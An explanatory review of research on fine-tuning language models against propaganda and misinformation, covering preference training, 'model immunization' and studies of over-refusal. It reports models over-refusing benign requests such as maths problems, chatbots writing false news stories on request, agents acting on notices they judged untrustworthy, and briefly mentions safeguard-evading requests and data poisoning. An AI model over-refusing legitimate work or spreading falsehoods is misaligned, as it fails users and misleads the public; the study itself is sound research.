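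SFT doesn't use the rejected article, while DPO and ORPO train the model to move away from it. This can make a model more discriminating. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, a model trained by SFT alone wrongly refused 40.5% of benign requests. Adding DPO cut this to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful request.

### Results on 250 new theses

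Jose and colleagues trained only one model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and went through the data 30 times. The requests for propaganda varied in wording during training. For the test, the researchers combined their original propaganda prompt, which was not in the training data, with 250 theses from another part of QProp.

| Model | Articles classed as propaganda | Rhetorical techniques per article |
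|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, no extra training | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

A separate set of detectors counted the techniques sentence by sentence. The total covers name-calling, loaded language, appeals to fear, flag-waving, and exaggeration or minimisation. The researchers dropped a sixth technique, casting doubt, because its detector agreed too rarely with human annotators. The counts are rough, and one detector flagged a report that sugar prices were "languishing at multi-year lows" as loaded language.

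All three methods clearly changed how the model wrote, but their ranking is less certain. ORPO and SFT differ by only ten articles out of 250 in the first column, which could easily be chance, although ORPO's lead on techniques is unlikely to be. DPO did worse than SFT in the first column and slightly better on techniques. It may also have started from a poorly prepared reference model. Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses if it has not had suitable training, and Jose and colleagues do not mention doing so.

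The remaining 10% and 14% probably overstate how much propaganda was left. Before any extra training, the detector classed 80 of the 553 articles that Llama wrote from the neutral prompt, or 14.4%, as propaganda. After SFT, the detector therefore flagged the model's articles about as often when it was asked for propaganda as it had flagged Llama's original neutral articles. Those 80 articles also seem to have stayed in the training data as preferred responses, in which case the model was trained to imitate some articles that the detector had flagged.

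A blinded check supports this reading. Two annotators looked at 50 articles from the ORPO model. One labelled 49 non-propaganda, and the other labelled all 50 that way. If the sample was typical, the detector would have flagged about five of the 50. The annotators came from the researchers' own group, and there was no similar check of the SFT or DPO articles.

The researchers had first tried a simpler method, giving GPT-4o a system instruction, which is text that a developer places ahead of the user's request. It told the model to be a factual assistant and not to produce propaganda. The detector still classed 99% of GPT-4o's articles as propaganda, the same share as without the instruction. This is good evidence that the two-sentence instruction had no effect on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It doesn't show whether training works better than instructions, because GPT-4o never had the training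 and the paper gives no result for Llama with the instruction. Some other models of the period, including o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused the propaganda prompt without the instruction.

### Neutral style and truth

The detector learned from labelled news stories what propaganda tends to look like, and it does not check facts. The same detector labelled the articles in the training pairs and then scored the result, so the model was tested on the distinction it had been trained to learn. The human annotators make it more credible that the articles were neutral in tone, but they did not judge whether the articles were true.

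Suppose someone gives the trained model the thesis that the Marlow Bay water plant has put forty children in hospital. A calm report of the admissions, with a statement from the health authority and a response from the utility, would do well on this test even if the model had invented all of it. It would probably also fool more people than an alarming version. Training on the dataset may even encourage such invention, because Jose and colleagues told Llama to base each neutral article "solely on this thesis" and to attribute claims to credible sources, but gave it no sources. They checked the theses by hand but do not report fact-checking the 553 neutral articles that Llama wrote from them.

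Researchers who need convincing false articles already use a neutral style. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test of how hard machine-written misinformation is to verify, includes a prompt for an article in an "authoritative, encyclopedic style" with specific names, dates and statistics. Another prompt has a model take a real article and change one key fact. A detector that looks for rhetoric would find little to flag in either kind of article.

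However, real propaganda often has a recognisable style, which is the best argument for training against it. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 French articles from a pro-Russian operation that ran 84 imitation news sites, probably with the help of Llama 3 models. These articles were vaguer, more negative and more opinionated than articles from the mainstream French press, and they quoted people about a third as often. A Llama model trained on pairs of neutral and propagandistic articles might have been much less useful to this operation.

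Jose and colleagues explicitly requested "propaganda-style messaging" in their test prompt, but the operators worded their instructions differently. One published article still contained the model's ten-point checklist of its instructions, which included condemning President Macron, writing positively about Putin and not mentioning other media. None of the points uses the word "propaganda". Jose and colleagues did not test whether the trained model would also resist a list of editorial demands like this one.

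### Rhetoric and persuasion

Cutting the number of rhetorical techniques per article from 24.1 to 1.8 may do less good than the size of the drop implies, because experiments with chatbots suggest that facts, or things that look like facts, often do more to change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in Britain discussed politics with language models. Models told to supply facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told simply to be persuasive. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than those given the simple instruction.

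The persuasive facts were also less reliable. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to supply information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Persuasion seemed to depend on the number of claims, not on the false ones in particular. In a follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that models were more persuasive than champion debaters. When the models had to write messages of human length at human speed, they lost their advantage over debaters who had practised against the AI.

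Both studies examined conversations, so their numbers do not carry over to news articles. Still, they make it risky to assume that drier articles are less persuasive. Propaganda that presents dubious statistics in a sober tone might be quite effective.

Measuring readers' opinions before and after they read the articles would show how persuasive the articles are. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, did this with 835 Americans and a Llama model of the same size, which they trained in the opposite direction, to be more persuasive. The starting version already had weakened refusals and some training on conspiracy websites. SFT on persuasive arguments then increased the change in readers' attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. Further preference optimisation, using a relative of DPO, added almost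 nothing (0.03). Jose and colleagues had no comparable test with readers, so nobody knows whether the ORPO model's articles would persuade fewer people than the original model's.

### Honest persuasion

Jose and colleagues did not test whether the trained models could still write legitimate persuasive text. They also did not test general ability, which Solaiman and Dennison had tested with PALMS. A model that answered every request with a neutral news report would have done extremely well on the test they did run.

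Training on these pairs is likely to do some damage, because the preferred response is always neutral, so the data include no request for which a passionate article is the right answer. Many of the features specified in the propaganda prompt, such as bold claims, an urgent tone and no opposing views, could also describe a charity appeal or an honest op-ed against a new road. A model that answered a council candidate's request for a leaflet with a balanced report on the candidate's strengths and weaknesses would be over-refusing, even though it had written something. Chen and colleagues also trained models on only one kind of response in their drug-request experiment, and those models failed to fulfil a good share of legitimate requests.

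The obvious experiment is to add benign counterparts, such as a request for the leaflet with a one-sided but honest leaflet as the target. Without results on such requests, a discrimination score also can't be calculated for any of the three trained models.

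## Training on false claims paired with corrections

The neutral articles that Jose and colleagues used taught a model how to write but didn't teach it which claims are false. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) proposed teaching this directly by mixing a small number of false claims, each marked as false and paired with a correction, into a larger body of truthful training data. They call the method model immunization. In a revised version of the paper, small models trained this way rejected 76.0% of the false claims in a held-out test, up from 45.8%. Raza and colleagues did not test whether the models would refuse to write an article promoting a false claim, which is a different task from rejecting the claim.

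### Teaching a model what is false

Earlier work on truthfulness mostly tried to make a model's own answers more accurate. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Katherine Tian and colleagues had a model write several answers to the same question, split each answer into claims, and checked them against Wikipedia. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model to prefer the more accurate answers. Compared with Meta's chat version of Llama 2, their model's error rate was 58% lower on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions.

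That method reduces unintentional errors, but the model itself generated the falsehoods in the training data. Hoaxes come from other people, and specialist knowledge does not reliably protect a model from them. The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation* describes a test in which Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave 20 models 3.4 million prompts containing fabricated medical information. Models tuned for medical use did consistently worse than general-purpose ones. The models were also more vulnerable to fabrications with an authoritative tone, which fits Raza and colleagues' argument that models learn persuasive wording as well as wrong facts.

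An immunization record for the invented water plant might look like this.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| False claim | "The new water plant in Marlow Bay has put forty children in hospital." |
| Label | False |
| Correction | "No. The hospital and the health authority have no such cases on record." |
| Truthful example from the rest of the data | A question about what chlorine does in drinking water, with a correct answer |

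The training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which makes the correction more probable when the claim comes up. Raza and colleagues describe this as penalising the model for agreeing with the claim, but the penalty is indirect. The probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1, so if training makes "No" a more likely way to begin the answer, "Yes" becomes less likely. Whether the training also affects requests that the dataset does not contain, such as a request for a news story about the forty children, depends on how the model generalises.

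### Dose, labels, quarantine and diversity

Raza and colleagues recommend that false claims make up 5–10% of the fine-tuning tokens. In their revised experiments, the benefit levelled off after 10%, and using 20% lowered the models' scores by 1.9 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

The main experiment used 1,611 false claims and 30,609 truthful question-answer pairs, so the claims made up exactly 5% of the examples, but not necessarily 5% of the tokens. If a claim with its correction were three times as long as the average question-answer pair, claims and corrections would make up about 14% of the tokens, which is above the recommended range. If it were a third as long, they would make up 1.7%. Anyone repeating the experiment with different data would need to know whether to hold the share of examples or the share of tokens at 5%.

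Repeating falsehoods in training might teach the model to treat them as true, and the labels are meant to prevent this. Raza and colleagues argue that their method is the opposite of data poisoning, in which an attacker slips false statements into training data as if they were true, because their false claims always come with a correction. This is reasonable, and their own results show no sign of poisoning. Their outside evidence is weaker. To support the claim that this kind of training improves factual robustness without harming accuracy, they cite *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, a study of image recognition.

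Quarantine means storing the false claims apart from the rest of the training data until they are needed. Independent fact-checkers confirm that a claim is false, reviewers check its label and correction, and a log records where it came from and which model was trained on it. These steps make accidents less likely, such as a later project copying the claims into its own data without the corrections, but they don't change what the model learns from a given record.

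A diverse set of false claims is harder to get. Raza and colleagues combine real hoaxes with model-written ones to cover topics that fact-checkers have missed. Model-written examples can be poor, however. Kanaan and colleagues had four models write misleading narratives about recent events in elections, health, finance, education and public services. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each narrative seemed credible and worth sharing, and accepted 8,201 of the 10,794. Two annotators then checked 150 of the accepted narratives.

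| Annotators' verdict | Narratives |
|---|---|
| True | 114 |
| Unverifiable | 28 |
| Misleading | 8 |
| Verifiably false | 0 |

The annotators often disagreed about whether a narrative was true or unverifiable, but they agreed completely on which were problematic. All eight misleading narratives contained a made-up statistic from the researchers' own prompts. If someone had labeled this collection "false" and asked a model to write the corrections, the resulting dataset would have presented mostly true statements as myths.

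The judging step also made the collection less varied. For the same topic and event, the judge model accepted 90% of narratives written as third-person reports but only 45% of those written as instructions to the reader. Filtering synthetic falsehoods for credibility may therefore produce a dataset with many imitation news reports and few scams. Kanaan and colleagues had to create the false notices for their main experiment separately.

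### Results on small models

The first version of the paper reported a small trial in which Raza and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 500 fact-checked falsehoods paired with short refutations. The model's truthfulness score rose from about 60% to 78%, while its accuracy on general factual questions fell from 85% to 84%. When asked about the theory that the Earth is hollow, the original model replied that the idea was not widely accepted. The fine-tuned model's reply began with "No" and called the idea a disproven myth.

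The revised version covers four small open models. On average, their TruthfulQA scores rose by 12.4 points and their MMLU scores fell by 0.5. On 200 false claims that were not in the training data, rejections rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. A 30-point rise on 200 claims is far too large to be chance, and the loss on MMLU is small enough to ignore.

TruthfulQA is a weaker guide. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released it in 2021 as a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, including one about what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. The questions have been public for years, so newer models may have seen the answers. A dataset of debunked myths is also likely to cover some of the same misconceptions. In the original scoring, "I have no comment" counts as a truthful answer, which is why Lin and colleagues scored informativeness separately. TruthfulQA also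 doesn't test how a model responds when asked to write something misleading.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the false claims. Raza and colleagues do not report a control model trained only on the 30,609 truthful pairs. Those pairs make up 95% of the examples, and training on them could plausibly improve a TruthfulQA score without the false claims. A control might also have shown a larger benefit from the method. When Kanaan and colleagues trained models only on genuine notices, the models became more willing to carry out harmful requests, so the benefit of their method was larger relative to this control than to the original model.

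The results on transfer between subjects have a similar gap. After training on health claims, the models rejected 84.2% of false health claims, 68.5% of false science claims and 61.8% of false political claims. The drop outside health suggests that part of what the models learned was specific to health. It is unclear how much carried over, because the results don't include how often the untrained models rejected false claims in each subject. If the untrained models already rejected 60% of false political claims, training on health made almost no difference to politics, but if they rejected 30%, it roughly doubled the rate.

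Raza and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, which is the most serious omission in their evaluation. A model that called every statement false would reject all 200 held-out claims, so a rejection rate means little without the rate at which the same model rejects true statements. They acknowledge the danger, giving the example of a model that learns so much about health misinformation that it will not discuss vaccines at all. MMLU would probably not reveal the problem, since picking an answer from a list is quite unlike responding to a parent's question about measles.

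### How far the vaccine analogy goes

The method takes its name from inoculation theory in psychology, which William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis were testing by 1961. The theory is that people become harder to persuade with a misleading argument once they have seen a weakened version of it together with a refutation. According to *Psychological inoculation can reduce susceptibility to misinformation in large rational agent networks*, meta-analyses have found inoculation to be one of the most robust frameworks for countering misinformation. Sander van der Linden writes in *A psychological vaccine against misinformation* that Google's inoculation campaigns reached most social media users in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, but that their effectiveness varied substantially between cultures.

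In 2026 the psychologist van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko extended the idea to models in *Large language models need immunisation to protect against misinformation*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Kanaan and colleagues cite this article and the work of Raza and colleagues as examples of immunizing models during training.

The analogy with inoculation is a reason to try the method, but little evidence that it works. A person who has been warned about a trick may stay alert for it and rehearse counterarguments, whereas fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to make a given text more probable. Raza and colleagues describe their contribution as recasting a standard method. Tests on models are needed to determine whether training on false claims paired with corrections helps them.

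Kanaan and colleagues tested a similar approach, using instructions in the prompt instead of training. They tested each of five models with a simple warning about misleading information, and again with a "prebunk" that contained a warning, example falsehoods and refutations. The simple warning reduced harmful actions by 8 to 21 percentage points in four of the models, compared with an unrelated message of the same length. The prebunk did no better than the warning in any of them, even when its examples had the same format as the attacks.

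The same experiments show why over-refusal needs measuring. A model can rate misleading items lower because it has become better at telling them apart from genuine ones, or because it now rates everything lower. Kanaan and colleagues separated the two using AUC, here the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen genuine item above a randomly chosen misleading one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC started at 0.672. Adding example falsehoods to the prompt lowered the model's ratings of genuine and misleading items alike but changed the AUC by less than 0.005, and adding an unrelated message had the same effect.

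That test used the generated narratives from the audit, most of which were not false, so the model had few false claims to detect. On the 196 notices that were false, warnings and prebunks did improve the AUC in all five models, by between 0.02 and 0.20. Better discrimination did not always change what the models did, however. Qwen3-14B became better at rating the notices but still acted on nearly all of them.

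### Answering a question and writing the story

Current chatbots are fairly good at correcting false claims, the skill that immunization teaches. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, to write two questions about each of 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. One question was neutral, and the other assumed that the narrative was true. For instance, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, so one question was why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots tested pointed out that this premise was wrong.

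Across all 30 questions, the chatbots debunked the narrative about three-quarters of the time. A response counted as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France because it attributed the story to a real magazine that had never published it, and did not express doubt until the sixth paragraph. People writing corrections for a training set could avoid this delay by putting the correction first, as the immunized GPT-2 did with the hollow Earth claim.

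The chatbots could all search the web, which probably explains much of their success with narratives that were only months old. No fixed collection of false claims could have included those narratives, and Raza and colleagues concede that new misinformation appears too quickly for any collection to keep up. Training on corrections may still help with older claims. NPR reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers have found that having fact-checking articles in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers.

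NewsGuard audited Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, and asked it to write text for publication, which none of the 30 questions did. *Mistral’s Le Chat, Europe’s Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026) describes the audit, which put ten false claims about the war in Iran to the chatbot in three ways. The table shows how many times out of ten Le Chat gave false information.

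| Type of request | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question about the claim | 1 | 1 |
| Question that assumes the claim is true | 6 | 7 |
| Request to turn the claim into a post or news story | 8 | 9 |

The claims are the same in every row, so the difference comes from the request. In English, Le Chat must have written up at least seven claims on request that it did not repeat when asked neutrally. One was probably the story that Iran had shot down an American F-15 near Kuwait, which Le Chat turned into a convincing breaking news article. Kuwait's air defences had in fact shot down three of the jets by mistake. The study was small, covering ten claims and one chatbot, and some of the writing requests included tricks to get around safeguards. Still, a gap between one and eight is hard to explain by chance.

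A test that asked only neutral questions would have given Le Chat 90%. Averaging the three types of request together also hides the problem. In January 2026, 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Under the method described in NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, the score includes all three types, so the 28% alone does not show whether the chatbots were misleading curious users or assisting propagandists.

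Refusal also varies among models that presumably know much the same facts. When Modi and colleagues asked directly for health disinformation, ChatGPT never produced it, while Microsoft's Copilot produced it in 14 of 30 attempts. ChatGPT was running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Copilot was running its predecessor, GPT-5. It seems unlikely that Copilot complied because it knew less about vaccines. Grok complied 19 times and Meta AI 14 times. Refusal varied even more among the models that Quelle and colleagues asked for propaganda posts.

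Immunization may well be useful preparation for teaching a model to refuse requests for misinformation. A model can hardly refuse to promote a claim on the grounds that it is false unless it can tell that the claim is false. Immunization could supply that knowledge, and other training could then teach the model to use it when someone asks for an article. However, nobody has shown that immunization leads to refusals on its own. Raza and colleagues call for tests of "elicitation resistance", meaning whether a user can still get the model to produce misinformation, but they have not run them.

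### Recognising a falsehood and acting on it

Kanaan and colleagues' work suggests that it might not, since their models often followed instructions in notices that they had just rated as untrustworthy. Google's Gemini-3.6-Flash did this least often. It rejected every false notice that asked for a payment or a password, but it acted on 48% of those about schedules, locations and procedures, even though it gave these an average credibility of only 1.70 out of 7. The model seems to have responded more to how dangerous the action looked than to whether the notice was believable.

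Two further experiments support this reading and show that the user's instruction affected the models' actions much more than their opinion of the notice did. In one, the researchers added obvious signs of a scam to 395 notices without changing what the notices claimed or requested. The models' credibility ratings fell by 0.96 points, but harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points. In the other, the simulated user forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, without asking for the specific action. Harmful actions fell to 54% of their earlier level, and legitimate actions fell by a similar proportion.

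A request for a false propaganda article is also an instruction, so if a model follows instructions that rest on a notice it distrusts, making it more distrustful of false claims may not stop it from writing them up. The comparison is imperfect because a model that acts on a false notice harms the user who relied on it, while a model that writes a false article does what its user wanted. Developers may have trained the model quite differently for the two situations.

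Training the model's behaviour directly worked better than trying to change its opinion. Kanaan and colleagues fine-tuned models on a paired dataset in which the target response to each false notice was a refusal to act, where Raza and colleagues would have used a correction. When the models first rated the notice, the trained Gemma-2-9B carried out 15.5% of the harmful actions in real-world attacks, compared with 85.3% for the untrained model with a prebunk in its prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 27.3% and 56.4%.

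When the models were not first asked for a credibility rating, the training gave less protection but also caused fewer errors on genuine requests. Gemma handled 99.0% of genuine requests correctly without the question, compared with 83.9% with it. Training had apparently made the model more likely to treat any request as suspect, especially when it was prompted to consider credibility. Llama's improvement without the question was also unstable. Across three training runs, the 95% interval for the difference from the control ranged from a reduction of 62 percentage points to an increase of 8.

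People rarely ask a chatbot to rate a document before using it, so the results without the rating question are a better guide to ordinary use. A developer could add the question automatically, but with some models this reduces correct actions as well as harmful ones. For the untrained Gemini model, adding a simple warning to the rating step reduced harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but it also reduced correct actions on genuine notices from 89% to 48%.

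A dataset meant to stop a model from writing false articles should probably include requests for them. The collection by Raza and colleagues would be a good starting point, because each of its 1,611 claims already has a correction. For the water plant, a builder could keep the question about whether forty children are in hospital and add two requests. One would ask for an alarming post saying that they are, with a refusal as the target. The other would ask for a news story about how the rumour spread, with the finished story as the target. All three prompts mention the same false claim, so a model could not get them right by learning to say "No" whenever the claim appears.

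## Training a model to keep answering legitimate requests

If a dataset trains a model to refuse requests for posts falsely claiming that the Marlow Bay water plant has put forty children in hospital, the model may stop writing about the plant altogether. The refusal doesn't show which part of the request was the problem, so training can make the model more likely to refuse requests that mention the town, the plant or the children, even without the false claim.

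Researchers have mainly tried two remedies, adding benign counterparts to the training data and changing the target response. Almost all the evidence comes from requests about crime, violence and hate speech, so applying it to misinformation involves some guesswork.

### How refusals spread

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues ran an early experiment that many later studies build on, reported in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023). They took 20,000 general examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and responses, and added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals of harmful requests. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, on each mixture. Without any safety examples, the model gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples made its responses much less harmful.

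With 2,000 safety examples, however, the model gave overcautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless questions that sounded dangerous. The problem did not show up on general benchmarks. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 77.2% without the safety examples and 77.1% with all 2,000. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the model was overcautious because the training data had too few harmless requests that looked harmful.

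The form of the training requests also affected how often models refused. Models trained to refuse questions, such as how to break into a house, complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse instructions, such as to write a guide to breaking in. Even the model with no safety examples tended to reject a hateful claim when asked for its opinion, but it would write an argument for the claim when told to. This is another reason to include writing tasks in both the harmful requests and the benign counterparts of a dataset against propaganda.

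The 50 harmless questions came from an early version of *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). The full version has 250 safe prompts of ten types, including figures of speech ("kill time") and violence in video games. It also has 200 unsafe prompts to identify models that comply with everything. In 2023, Llama 2 with its original system instruction fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. For example, it treated a question about where to buy a can of Coke as a request for illegal drugs.

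Röttger and colleagues attribute unnecessary refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that a model reacts too strongly to particular words. For example, a version of Mistral 7B with a safety instruction refused on ethical grounds to help a film director blow up a fake hospital. None of XSTest's ten types of safe prompt covers misinformation, so a model could pass the test and still refuse to write a council candidate's leaflet.

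Single words are only part of the problem. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trace the spread of refusals to how similar two requests are inside the model. In simplified form, let *z*(*x*) be the model's score for opening its response to request *x* with a refusal. A training step on a harmful request *x* moves the model's parameters in the direction that raises *z*(*x*), which is the gradient ∇*z*(*x*). For a different request *x*′, the score then changes by about

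*η* × *e* × (∇*z*(*x*′) · ∇*z*(*x*))

where *η* is the size of the step and *e* is how far the model still is from the target. The term in brackets is large when the two scores depend on the parameters in similar ways. Training the model to refuse *x* then also trains it to refuse *x*′, even if *x*′ is harmless.

Lu and colleagues repeated the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs recipe on three newer models, using 1,000 refusals. In the model where they tracked this similarity, it stayed high throughout training between harmful requests and harmless ones that looked harmful. Refusals of both kinds of request rose together. At one stage, the probability of a refusal reached about 10% even for a request to describe how a hurricane forms.

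To remedy this, they add a stage before refusal training to push apart the model's internal representations of the two kinds of request. They tested it on 1,319 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of 80,000 machine-written prompts that look harmful but are not. Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of these with the extra stage and 34% without it, and its responses to harmful requests were about as safe (94% with the stage versus 95% without). Its writing may have suffered slightly, since a judge model preferred its responses to the ordinary version's only 46% of the time.

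They also tried the simpler remedy of adding XSTest prompts, which sound alarming but are harmless, to the training data. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on OR-Bench from 34% to 53% but did not improve the other two models' scores.

### Matching the benign examples to the harmful ones

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why models refuse legitimate requests. Refusal triggers are the harmless parts of harmful training requests that a model comes to associate with refusing. In one example, which is close to misinformation, a user asks for help creating a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as genuine customers. A model that learns to refuse this request may also start refusing harmless ones that begin "Can you help me" or involve making a video.

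To isolate what triggered refusals, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful request to remove only the harm. For example, breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became opening one legally to retrieve them. They kept only the rewrites that GPT-4o would answer. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 4% of these rewrites. After fine-tuning on refusals of the harmful originals alone, it refused all the rewrites. When the training also included benign examples, it refused 71% of the rewrites but only 45% of loose paraphrases of them, so the refusals were concentrated on requests that closely resembled the harmful ones.

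Xue and colleagues then turned the triggers into benign training examples by pairing them with helpful answers. They compared 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 general ones from Alpaca, using the same harmful examples in both cases. The table shows some results for Llama 3.

| Test | Before training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
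| School maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 17% | 100% | 59% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The matched examples prevented many refusals of legitimate requests with only a small loss of safety, but they did not eliminate the problem. Xue and colleagues write that their method brought refusals below the original model's level, but their figures for this model show that refusals increased on every benign test. They also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which would miss weakened answers that contained no such phrase.

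This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of matching, because a model that refuses 96% of school maths problems is badly broken. Bianchi and colleagues saw no such collapse when they mixed refusals with 20,000 Alpaca examples. The weighting of harmful and benign examples in training may partly explain the high refusal rate.

A second comparison is more convincing because it changed only how closely the benign examples matched the harmful ones. When the benign examples used the triggers themselves, the model refused 21% of everyday requests, compared with 60% when they used loose paraphrases. But it also answered more harmful requests, 8% compared with 4%. The result may explain why the XSTest prompts helped so little with two of the models that Lu and colleagues trained, since a question about killing time at an airport has little in common with most harmful requests.

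Matching is harder for misinformation. In the filing cabinet request, a model can find the harm in the words "break into" and "steal". The post about forty children has no such words, and it is harmful because the claim is false. Someone who knows the facts has to write the counterparts, and each one should preserve a different part of the harmful request:

- To keep the speaker, ask for a Facebook post by a local nurse about when to take a feverish child to hospital.
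- To keep the alarming event, ask for a news story about a real outbreak that did put forty children in hospital.
- To keep the target, ask for an angry but accurate post about the water plant's cost.

If the model writes all three but refuses the original, it can't be relying on the nurse, the children or the anger alone.

### FalseReject and its share of misinformation

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, automated the writing of harmless requests that look harmful. Their process has five steps:

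1. A model lists the people, places, objects and ideas in a harmful prompt from an existing safety dataset.
2. A second model, the generator, uses the list to write a prompt that sounds dangerous but is harmless.
3. A third model judges whether the prompt is really unsafe and explains why. The generator uses this explanation to make its next attempt sound worse.
4. Four other models receive the prompt. If none of them refuses it, the generator tries again.
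5. A final model decides whether the prompt is both alarming and harmless.

This produced about 15,000 training prompts and 1,100 test prompts in 44 categories. Human annotators checked the test prompts. The test is hard because of step 4. Eight models refused about 40% of its prompts on average, compared with 12% for XSTest and 6% for OR-Bench.

The same step favours borderline requests. One of the example prompts that Zhang and colleagues gave the generator asks for the most lethal pressure points in the human body, which some developers would want a model to answer cautiously. For misinformation, rewarding prompts that resemble requests for propaganda could easily produce some real requests for it, and the training set would then teach models to write propaganda.

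Each target response distinguishes the safe and unsafe meanings of the request, answers the safe one in full, warns about the unsafe one and ends with a reminder to be careful. For their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues mixed only 1,300 of the 15,000 training examples with 12,000 general ones. They fine-tuned five small models and compared them with versions trained only on the general data.

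Llama-3 8B's success rate rose from 57% to 99% on the FalseReject test and from 45% to 65% on hard OR-Bench prompts, with no loss of safety on harmful requests. But Zhang and colleagues counted "safe partial compliance" as a success on both harmful and benign requests. A model that gave every user a partial answer and a warning would therefore score 100% on both, and the four-part target response comes close to teaching this behavior. The results show that the models mostly stopped refusing outright, but not that a campaigner would get a usable op-ed without an added paragraph on the dangers of one-sided writing.

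Four of FalseReject's 44 categories deal directly with misinformation: fake news, false advertising, conspiracy theories and false common knowledge. Zhang and colleagues balanced the topics, so if the categories are about equal in size, these four contain about 1,400 training prompts and 100 test prompts. About 120 of the 1,300 examples they used for fine-tuning would come from these categories. Other categories, such as political beliefs and medical advice, are close enough to be useful. Zhang and colleagues give no results by category, so the gains on misinformation could be larger or smaller than average.

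### Five possible target responses

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. A model has at least five options for responding to a misinformation request, such as one for "a two-minute speech for Thursday's council meeting about how the new water plant has put forty children in hospital".

| Target response | Example | Main weakness |
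|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | A worried parent learns nothing |
| Refusal with reasons | "I'm sorry, but I can't write this speech. The hospital has no such cases on record." | The parent still has no speech |
| Correction | "The hospital and the health authority have no record of any child falling ill because of the plant." | It needs a reliable source for the facts |
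| Neutral version | "Marlow Bay's new water plant has opened. The hospital has no record of illness linked to it." | It is a news report, and the user wanted a speech |
| Partial help | "I have heard frightening rumours about our water. I ask the utility to publish its test results tonight." | It may keep the rumour alive |

The best choice depends on who is asking, which the model doesn't know. The parent would probably prefer partial help, perhaps with the correction first. A propagandist would gain nothing from the correction but might accept the partial help, since a speech about "frightening rumours" can have much of the same effect as the original lie. A builder could reduce this risk by having the speech state that the hospital has no cases on record.

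### How the wording of a refusal affects other requests

The target response also affects how the model handles harmless requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split the refusals in a safety dataset into a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and the reason that follows. They fine-tuned four models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the responses to the harmful requests. A judge model then graded the results and gave no credit for partial refusals of harmless prompts.

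The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Target response in training | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Malicious requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reason | 39% | 2% |
| Statement only | 48% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% |
| Reason only, in generic terms | 66% | 2% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 80% | 5% |

Adding a reason after the apology in the training refusals didn't help the model keep answering legitimate requests, but removing the apology and leaving only the reason helped. After training on reasons alone, the model declined to explain how to blow up a house but did explain how to blow up a balloon. When the training refusals also included the apology, it refused both requests.

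The apology seems to make the model refuse harmless prompts mostly because it is a fixed opening. When Kim and Kim moved it to the end of the response, the model answered 60% of the harmless prompts. When they replaced it with "Thank you for asking!" before the reasons, the model answered only 44%, although that phrase doesn't express a refusal. A fixed opening probably makes it easy for the model to choose its first words based on superficial features of the request.

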